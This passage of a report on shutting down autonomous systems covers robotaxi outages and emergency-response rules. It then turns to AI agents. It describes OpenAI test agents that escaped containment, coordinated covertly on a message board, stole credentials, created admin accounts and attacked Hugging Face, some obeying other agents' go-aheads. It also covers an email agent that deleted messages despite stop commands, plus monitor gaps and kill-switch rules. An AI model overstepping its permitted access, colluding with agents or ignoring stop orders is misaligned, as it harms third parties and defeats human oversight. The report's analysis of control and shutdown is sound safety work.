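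Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system. That would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is an outsider's inference. Baidu had still not commented on the cause four weeks later, when China suspended new robotaxi licenses, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that some cities gradually began issuing licenses again after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

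Cruise had similar trouble in San Francisco in 2022. On 18 May, it lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to passengers or remotely steer stopped cars to the roadside. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped within a 90-minute period, and as many as 20 created a jam downtown. One driver stuck between several of the cars drove over the median to get out.

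Cruise replied that its cars had been able to move over on 18 May as part of their fallback. This conflicts with the documents, which describe the cars as sitting in the street. Both accounts could be partly true if some cars found a place to pull over and others did not.

If Zhu is right about Wuhan, all three of these outages had a different cause from the one in the blackout. In the blackout, Waymo's assistants could still answer, but too slowly, so more staff would have helped. When a fleet loses its server, more staff can't help because they can't reach the cars. Each car has to find a safe place to stop by itself. German law requires this whenever a car's link fails, but if hundreds of cars lose the link together, they will all be looking for a space at once.

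An operator can reduce this risk by using separate servers and cellular networks for different parts of the fleet, so that one fault strands only some of the cars. Where the law permits, the operator could also let cars that lose their link finish their trips if nothing else is wrong, but then nobody could stop those cars remotely until the link returned.

### Cars with empty batteries

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, this time without a power failure. After a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge, heavy traffic trapped dozens of them in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that Waymo staff and the authorities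 took several hours to get through the jam and clear the cars.

Waymo said in a statement that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several vehicles, and did not mention batteries. Many people in the area lost phone service that night, so the cars may also have had trouble reaching their assistants. Koopman pointed out that Waymo has only a few dozen assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once even if every car can connect.

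The update Waymo made after the blackout concerned dark signals, so it could not have helped a car with an empty battery. A better queue for requests would not have helped either, because such a car cannot carry out any advice. Only people on the spot can remove it, and they have to reach it through the jam it is helping to cause.

A car in gridlock has already stopped but needs enough energy to leave the road later, so the industry's advice to keep enough power in reserve for a controlled stop does not quite fit this case. A driverless electric car presumably also keeps using power for its sensors and computers while it waits. An operator could set a higher reserve before a big event and send a car to park while it still has room to move. The operator would have to predict the jam, which should not be too hard for a fireworks display on a known date.

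Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary after the event. He wanted Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it" by showing in advance that it could keep people moving and respond to breakdowns as they happen. Waymo answered that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. That record shows its cars can cope with many crowds, but if those events did not trap dozens of cars at once, they did not test what Lurie asked about.

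## Stopped cars in the way of emergency crews, and the American rules that followed

In early March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way to the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. First responders had to take over the car and steer it out of the way, according to *When Stopping Fails*, a June 2026 survey of such incidents by Yash Tandon and four colleagues at the University of California. The survey does not establish whether the delay harmed any victims. The stop may have been a good one under SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition, which considers only the risk of a crash.

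San Francisco's emergency crews reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but they delayed crews and distracted them from the emergencies.

Moving cars can get in the way too. In August 2023, a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck that was crossing against a red light with its siren, lights and horn on, and the two collided. At the time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. Instead, it agreed with Cruise on a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

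Crews may also struggle to reach someone who can move the car. During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

### Perception, planning and control

Tandon and colleagues sort eleven entries by the part of the driving system that failed. Perception detects and recognizes what is around the car, planning works out a path, and control steers, accelerates and brakes to follow it. They class driving through emergency scenes and into downed wires as a perception failure. Several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. This was a planning failure because the cars were right to stop but stopped in poor places. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and could not clear the road, which counts as a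 control failure.

Seven of the eleven entries have two labels. Control appears seven times, planning six and perception five. These totals are weak evidence of which part of the system most needs work, because the labels are based on press reports, city filings and testimony rather than the cars' own data. Some labels also fit the definitions badly. For example, if ten cars stop at the same moment, a shared cause such as a lost connection seems more likely than ten separate faults in steering or braking.

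In several of the survey's "stopping incidents," the car moved when it should have stayed put. One car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. Police pulled over another for driving at night without headlights, and after the officer walked away, it moved forward and then stopped again. A rule that made cars clear the road faster would have helped the ambulance in Austin, but it would make cases like these worse.

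Tandon and colleagues admit that their sample is small and that no central system collects such reports. They say they aimed for a representative sample, but nobody could check whether it is representative without knowing which incidents they missed. Five of the eleven entries come from one legislative hearing in 2024, and one concerns a food delivery robot that held up a fire truck in Hollywood. Some entries describe a single event, while others summarize a pattern that a city had complained about for months.

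A collection like this cannot show how often cars block emergency crews, because the news covers cars that block an ambulance but not those that wait at the curb while it passes. San Francisco's transportation authority argued in January 2023 that emergency calls captured only a fraction of unplanned stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice. Records can also overstate robotaxis' share of the obstructions, since fire crews who log every robotaxi in their path may not log every double-parked van. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers would require knowing how often each met an emergency vehicle, and how often and for how long each got in the way.

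California's new reporting rules will supply part of this. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how many minutes the car stood still, the road's speed limit, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. This is close to the record of stops that the UN rules may fail to produce. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if the car was in an active lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after nearly all of their stops in the blackout, so very few of those stops would have counted. A car that held up an ambulance for three minutes until a remote assistant answered would not appear in the figures.

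### The federal letter

On 8 July 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It did not give the number of incidents. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, called the problem a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman had used for the Cruise crash, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were "edge cases". He pointed out that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or jailed.

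In the letter, NHTSA told developers to concentrate on the problem immediately and said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The letter sets no deadline for the fix, although the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* presented the end of July as one. It names no penalty but warns that NHTSA will keep using its enforcement authority against developers who leave significant safety problems unsolved.

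The letter gave no one at the roadside any new power. A police officer facing a stopped robotaxi has no federal channel for ordering it to move, and the company has no federal deadline for responding. NHTSA can push a company to improve its software, as it did with Cruise, but that takes weeks or months. The agency has also begun work on national performance standards and new safety guidance, according to its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In the same release, the agency celebrates cuts in red tape, so it is unclear how strict the standards will be.

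### Texas: a plan on file

Companies have needed state authorization to run automated vehicles commercially in Texas since 28 May 2026, as San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* reported. The legislature had created the requirement a year earlier in Senate Bill 2807. On 2 June, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) that it had begun enforcement and opened an online complaint process for serious safety concerns.

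Applicants mostly certify their own compliance. According to TxDMV (2026), they must state that each vehicle obeys traffic law, has a recording device and insurance, and can reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails. They must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) has their plan for how emergency workers should deal with the vehicle. The authorization is free and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

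Who may stop or move a car, and how, therefore depends largely on each company's plan. None of the conditions for an authorization sets a time limit for answering a call. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies as of 27 February 2026. A firefighter who meets an unfamiliar vehicle may first have to find out whose it is and then look up the right plan. Citizen Portal reported that the DPS has proposed rules to make this easier by requiring a publicly accessible telephone number and a code on the vehicle that links to the plan when scanned with a phone.

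Waymo's plan was already on that list a few days before its car blocked the road in Austin. The plan may have helped responders move the car, but it did not keep the car out of their way.

A company that breaks the rules can lose its authorization. CDLLife's *Texas launches system for public complaints about driverless commercial vehicles* quotes the department as saying it will act if a vehicle "is not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. Read literally, both conditions must hold. A company could argue that a car with working brakes and sensors was in safe condition even while it blocked an ambulance. It could also argue that the car did not have to reach a minimal risk condition, which Texas requires only after a system failure. A regulator who took Morrison's view would reply that a car unable to deal with emergency scenes is not safe to operate.

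### California: 30 seconds to answer, two minutes to clear an area

California has gone much further. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, gives emergency officials several ways to direct a driverless car, starting on 1 July 2026. The table is based on FindLaw's text of the law.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it must allow | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Dispatchers, police, first responders and other emergency officials | A remote operator can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs | An operator picks up within 30 seconds |
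| Two-way voice link on the car | Officials near the car | The same | The official reaches an operator within 30 seconds |
| Override system, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | They immobilize or move the car themselves | None |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency officials | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area | The company sends the direction within two minutes |

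The California DMV included the same limits in the regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. For deployed cars, the *Order to Adopt* applies them to Level 4 and 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The law itself exempts heavy trucks from the voice link and the override but not from the telephone line or the area messages.

All of these limits apply to how soon the company responds, not how soon the road is clear. An operator who answers after 20 seconds and then takes ten minutes to move the car has met the 30-second rule. An operator who answers in time but puts the caller on hold has arguably met it too, provided the operator knows what the cars are doing.

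The two-minute rule has a similar gap. A car at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometers in two minutes, so one that starts several blocks away could drive into a fire scene before the company has to send the direction. The rule also does not specify how quickly the cars must leave once the direction is sent. That may be unavoidable, since traffic or fire hoses could trap a car trying to leave. But a regulator could at least require companies to report how long each clearance took.

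The law also mostly requires operators to be able to move a car as an official directs, rather than to obey. The California DMV's rules for remote assistants, which also cover deployed cars, are firmer. During a vehicle inspection or traffic stop, assistants must comply with police commands and may not make the car move unless an officer directs it. A crash scene may not count as either, so the crews who told Cruise's staff to keep the car still over a trapped woman might not have been able to rely on this rule.

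Remote assistants must also be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there with no automated functions running. Under German law, by contrast, the system still determines where the car stops after a supervisor deactivates it. California's rule gives the assistant more control, which is useful when officers want a car to stop short of a fire hose, but an assistant with a poor view could stop the car on a railroad crossing.

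A January 2026 draft of the California DMV's regulations, *Express Terms* (2026), uses SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition, which covers only the risk of a crash. The obligation to get out of the way therefore comes from the separate rules on emergency crews.

### What happens to a company that does not comply

California's law bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the rules on the telephone line, voice link and override. Deployment permits don't expire, so this requirement affects an established robotaxi service mainly when it wants to expand. The law sets no fine for a late answer.

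The DMV's new powers probably matter more. It can now reduce a company's fleet in a particular area, shorten its hours, exclude certain roads or weather, or require a person in each car. In 2023 it needed Cruise's consent to reduce the company's fleet. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before restricting, suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. A company has five days to contest an immediate order by requesting a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company must describe how it has dealt with the problem and satisfy the DMV before its cars can return to the road. This resembles Germany's rule for restarting a single car, except that here the company provides the explanation.

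Police officers can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the car's behavior as dangerous. The California State Assembly paper dates this power from 1 January 2026, although the DMV did not adopt the rules for the notices until April. The paper also notes that the notice has no specified penalty and that the police need not send the DMV a copy, so the regulator depends on the company to report itself.

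Koopman thinks the lack of a fine matters less than it seems. He told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that even a ticket of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that keeping count of violations might be enough to change its behavior. That could work if the DMV uses the count to decide on restrictions. According to the paper for the June hearing, it was still unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do with a notice.

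### The companies' objections

The first draft of the area rule was stricter. It barred anyone from operating a driverless car in the area until the agency that had closed it allowed travel to resume (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went beyond the 2024 law, which only requires a company to send its fleet a direction. The DMV agreed and changed the definition, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

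The change affects who bears the risk when a car fails to follow a direction. Under the draft, a car in the closed area would have broken the rule whatever its company had done. Under the final text, a company seems to comply if it sends the direction in time, even if one of its cars then drives into the area. The California DMV's press release announcing the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes the stricter version. It states that any car inside the zone must exit, that no more may enter, and that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. The DMV could perhaps reach the same result through its general power to act against unreasonable risks, but the area rule alone does not clearly support that result.

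The commenters had the better legal argument, and the final version also has a practical advantage. Each message must state how long the area stays closed, and officials can extend that time. Under the draft, if an agency forgot to lift a closure, the streets would have stayed closed to driverless cars indefinitely. But under the final version, if a busy incident commander forgets to extend the closure, cars may return while the emergency continues.

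The industry also complained that the draft's definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers differed from industry standards, and the DMV changed them to match SAE's. The requirement for a voice link on the car could still be challenged in court. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, argues that federal law may override it because NHTSA regulates vehicle design. If a court agreed, the requirement for a telephone line would probably remain, since it concerns how a company runs its service.

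A bill before California's legislature would require the remote staff of commercial driverless vehicles to be in the United States and hold a California license, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The DMV currently accepts foreign licenses, so remote staff can work abroad.

### Checking who is calling

Someone pretending to be a firefighter could also use a channel that lets firefighters stop or move a car. California's law does not say how a company should check who is contacting it. Officials may send an area message by any "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include ordinary phone calls and email. The list of people who count as emergency officials is open-ended, so a company cannot safely turn someone away just because their job is not listed.

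The DMV requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". This should help against a hacker who sends signals to the car, but it does little against a caller who deceives an operator, because the car then receives a genuine command from an authorized employee.

The law gives the company time to set up a check for area messages. When an official gives notice that they want to start sending messages, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply everything the official needs. It could use that time to register telephone numbers or issue codes, although nothing requires it to. The telephone line and the voice link have no such preparation period, and one would be hard to add because a fire crew from a neighboring county may need a car moved immediately and may never have dealt with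 the company before.

The right amount of checking depends on the harm a false command could do. A false area message only makes cars avoid a few blocks until it expires. A false order to immobilize a car could leave a passenger alone with someone who means to rob them, and a false order to move could send the car toward people. Companies could act on area messages quickly and check orders to move a car more carefully, such as by looking through its cameras or calling the dispatch center back. The time limits allow this, because the 30-second limit covers only the operator's answer, while the two-minute limit for an area message includes any check. Anyone who let outsiders intervene in the work of software agents could likewise check new instructions for an agent more carefully than requests to pause it.

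Some ways of stopping a car don't require a call. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The code Texas has proposed for vehicles would give passersby the same instructions it gives firefighters. Keeping those instructions secret would be worse, though, because the people who need them most urgently may never have seen that type of car.

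Hand signals raise the same problem for the car itself. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that, under controlled conditions, recognized traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. But recognizing a raised palm as "stop" doesn't establish whether the person raising it is a police officer. Tandon and colleagues propose that a car estimate its confidence in the gesture and in the person's authority separately, and use both estimates to decide whether to obey. The second estimate would depend largely on cues such as uniforms and flashing lights, which an impostor can buy and smoke can hide from a camera.

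## OpenAI in July 2026: how running AI agents were stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then shut the agents down in stages over ten days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report, describes the shutdown and the signals that came before it.

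Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's own account. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But according to Casar (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to OpenAI's chief executive, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI started the final shutdown after that period, on 19 July.

### Warnings before the shutdown

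| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had crashed under the agents' activity | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
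| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement publicly |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the people on call knew roughly what was happening. They saw that the agents were using the shared service to leave each other messages and move through the network, but they still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't say why. A test of hacking skill probably sets off security alarms even when it goes as planned, so the staff may have mistaken the agents' activity for normal test behavior.

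A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the evaluations in early July, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Casar complains that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after both alerts. That is slightly unfair about the second alert, but the interruption achieved little because OpenAI restarted before it understood the problem.

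### Ten days to stop everything

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. OpenAI's technical report lists several actions the agents took in between. At about 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they began stopping runs.

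The main break-in at Hugging Face had taken place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own staff and agents had detected and stopped the activity on its servers, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. OpenAI's shutdown therefore came too late to help Hugging Face much and mostly protected OpenAI itself.

Ending the runs did not undo what the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The company also cut the research environment's access to outside networks.

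By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the activity, and had locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of what was running. It has since worked on tools that can find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task, so responders don't have to track down each run separately.

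### Tasks "without a safe exit"

The agents were also unlikely to stop by themselves. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

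$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". Some may be impossible, as ExploitGym had warned. The agents rarely gave up and turned to increasingly forbidden methods the longer they worked. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence, among other things, and had given the agents far more room to reason than its public products allow. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, because agents presumably spend longer on tasks they can't solve, and those given more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the message board.

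An agent may be as hard to stop when it is unsure whether it has finished a task as when it can't finish. Some agents had read online that the grader would also check how they found the answer, so even after finding it they kept attacking Hugging Face for material that might satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the extra work didn't improve their scores.

A simplified example shows why ordinary scoring encourages this. Suppose a grader gives one point for an accepted answer and nothing otherwise. An agent that continues has a probability $p$ of getting the point, while stopping earns nothing, so continuing is never worse, however small $p$ is. If the grader also gives $s$ points for stopping, stopping is better when $p<s$.

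OpenAI is now extending training of roughly this kind by making wider use of graders that assess how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. Assessing the method is essential because $p$ includes the chance of getting away with cheating. An agent with a 90% chance of cheating successfully would still do better by continuing unless stopping earned more than 0.9 points.

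The risk is that agents will learn to give up too easily. With $s=0.2$, an agent would do best to abandon every task it had less than a 20% chance of solving, including many it could sometimes solve. Rewarding only justified stops would avoid this, but it would require identifying which tasks are broken. OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Its August account includes no results from the new training.

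An agent that stops may start again. One agent paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, but the rest continued. Casar, citing the published investigations, writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board, some 700 joined the attack and none alerted a human. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

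### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes automated monitors that examine the agents' actions and their available written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

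An agent could therefore run for an hour after the monitors first detect a problem, and OpenAI would still meet both targets. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) mentions only the second target, which makes the response sound faster than it may be.

The more important change is that a severe alert now leads to a pause unless somebody can show that it is wrong, so the run is paused when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The alert that day was not wrong, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe.

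If the rule had been in force on 19 July, it could have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But it might not have applied, because the first sign that day was unusual account activity, which OpenAI did not yet connect with Hugging Face and might not have rated as severe. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

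Monitors can also miss things altogether, and then neither time limit starts. OpenAI's rival Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and reported the results in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them every time. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of the amount used by the runs it monitors.

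### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

OpenAI's technical report says that staff who are paged may end the experiment. OpenAI has also promised a new protocol with clearer rules on who decides on pauses, containment and restoration, but the report does not name the people or posts that will hold each power. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time.

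Neither of OpenAI's August posts sets a test for restarting as definite as the 30-minute limit for pausing, even though the problem on 7 July was restarting too soon. After the break-in, OpenAI examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. A simple test for restarting would be to require a written explanation of the original alert from someone who did not run the experiment.

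### Should the check come before the pause?

Under the 30-minute rule, the agent can keep working while people check the alert. In July, OpenAI described a monitor for long-running agents that can instead pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

Which order is better depends on what a mistake costs. Let $q$ be the probability that an alert is genuine, $h$ the harm per minute if it is, and $c$ the cost per minute of holding up a harmless run. If checking takes $v$ minutes, then checking first costs $qhv$ on average and pausing first costs $(1-q)cv$. Pausing first is better when

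$$\frac{h}{c}>\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When one alert in ten is genuine, pausing before checking is better if a minute of harm is more than nine times as bad as a minute of delay. The length of the check doesn't affect which order is better, because a quicker check reduces the delay from pausing first and the harm from checking first in the same proportion.

The threshold of nine times seems easy to pass for an agent that may be breaking into another company. A large training run is a harder case because a pause leaves a lot of expensive hardware idle, which may be why OpenAI allows time to check first. That reason for waiting is much weaker for an evaluation like ExploitGym, where a short pause delays a test result.

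OpenAI eventually aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human check from the most urgent cases. While a bill on AI kill switches was pending in the House, the company also told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Automatic shutdown would make false alarms more disruptive, so OpenAI probably needs to improve its monitors first or limit automatic shutdown to pauses that people can easily reverse.

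### Deciding to stop and being able to

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule, another agent, an internal research model, reached the internet from a restricted training environment. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed and that OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

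The 30-minute rule limits how long people may take to verify an alert, not how long the stop takes once they decide. A failed kill switch can therefore cause a long delay even after a prompt decision.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research runs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system works as described, the 30 minutes allowed for verification are about 50 times as long as the stop, and saving more time would require faster detection and decisions.

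The system also stops model output if it fails, so a fault could halt OpenAI's research, but an agent would gain nothing by disabling the system. That matters because the agents in July obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Stopping a model's output would still leave any accounts and programs its agents had created, so a cleanup like the one on 20 July would still be needed.

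### The email agent that kept deleting

In a smaller case from February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, knew immediately that she wanted to stop an agent but couldn't do it from where she was. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, and had told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages instead, and kept going when she sent commands to stop from her phone.

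To stop the agent, Yue had to rush to the computer it was running on, "like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*.

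She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She thinks the size of her real inbox caused the trouble. When an agent has read more text than its model can handle at once, the software compresses the earlier part so that the agent can continue, which is called compaction. She suspects that her instruction to confirm first may have been lost during compaction, but part of what had happened still puzzled her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

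Compaction might explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent continued despite new messages telling it to stop. The agent may not have read them until it had finished a batch of work, or it may have read them and carried on. Nothing in her account shows that it was trying to avoid shutdown, as some models have in experiments.

Either way, the commands she sent from her phone were messages that could work only if the agent read and followed them. Her actions at the computer did not depend on the agent's cooperation. An app's stop button may or may not depend on it, and a user may not find out which until the button fails. A user could check by starting a harmless task, such as labeling old newsletters, and pressing the button halfway through.

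### Stop controls in other agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed the controls of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they could work autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. The summary does not give results for the remaining six.

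On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployed agent. Stopping all of them because one agent in fifty misbehaved would interrupt the other 49, which gives a company's staff a reason to hesitate. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a more precise control, an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

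Users also need to see when something is wrong. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached their limit. Two of the five agents that operate a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to intervene between the first instruction and the end of the task.

These figures are based on what companies had published. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers did not test the agents, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Some agents without a documented stop control may have one, and some of the 20 documented controls may not work when a user needs them. An agent that accepted a typed "stop" could have counted as having a control even if it behaved like Yue's agent.

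## Laws and bills that require an off switch for AI

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what stop controls to build. No U.S. federal law requires the developer of a powerful AI model to be able to shut it down. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

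The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the government a power designed specifically for shutting down AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The incident brought the bill attention but probably did not shape the draft on Lieu's site, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

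### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going US cloud price. The bill applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

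O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, objects that revenue and computing are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a new company whose first model sold very well from February onward would need no switch until the following January. The computing test depends on prices. At $3 per processor-hour, $100 million buys about 33 million hours, and at $2 it buys 50 million. If the government applied current prices to older models, a model could drop out of coverage as computing got cheaper, without becoming less dangerous.

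The Department of Homeland Security could correct some of this. Through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, it would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. It would have to consider what the models can do, the burden on small businesses, and how companies release their models' weights. The last factor matters because a company cannot switch off copies of a model that others have downloaded.

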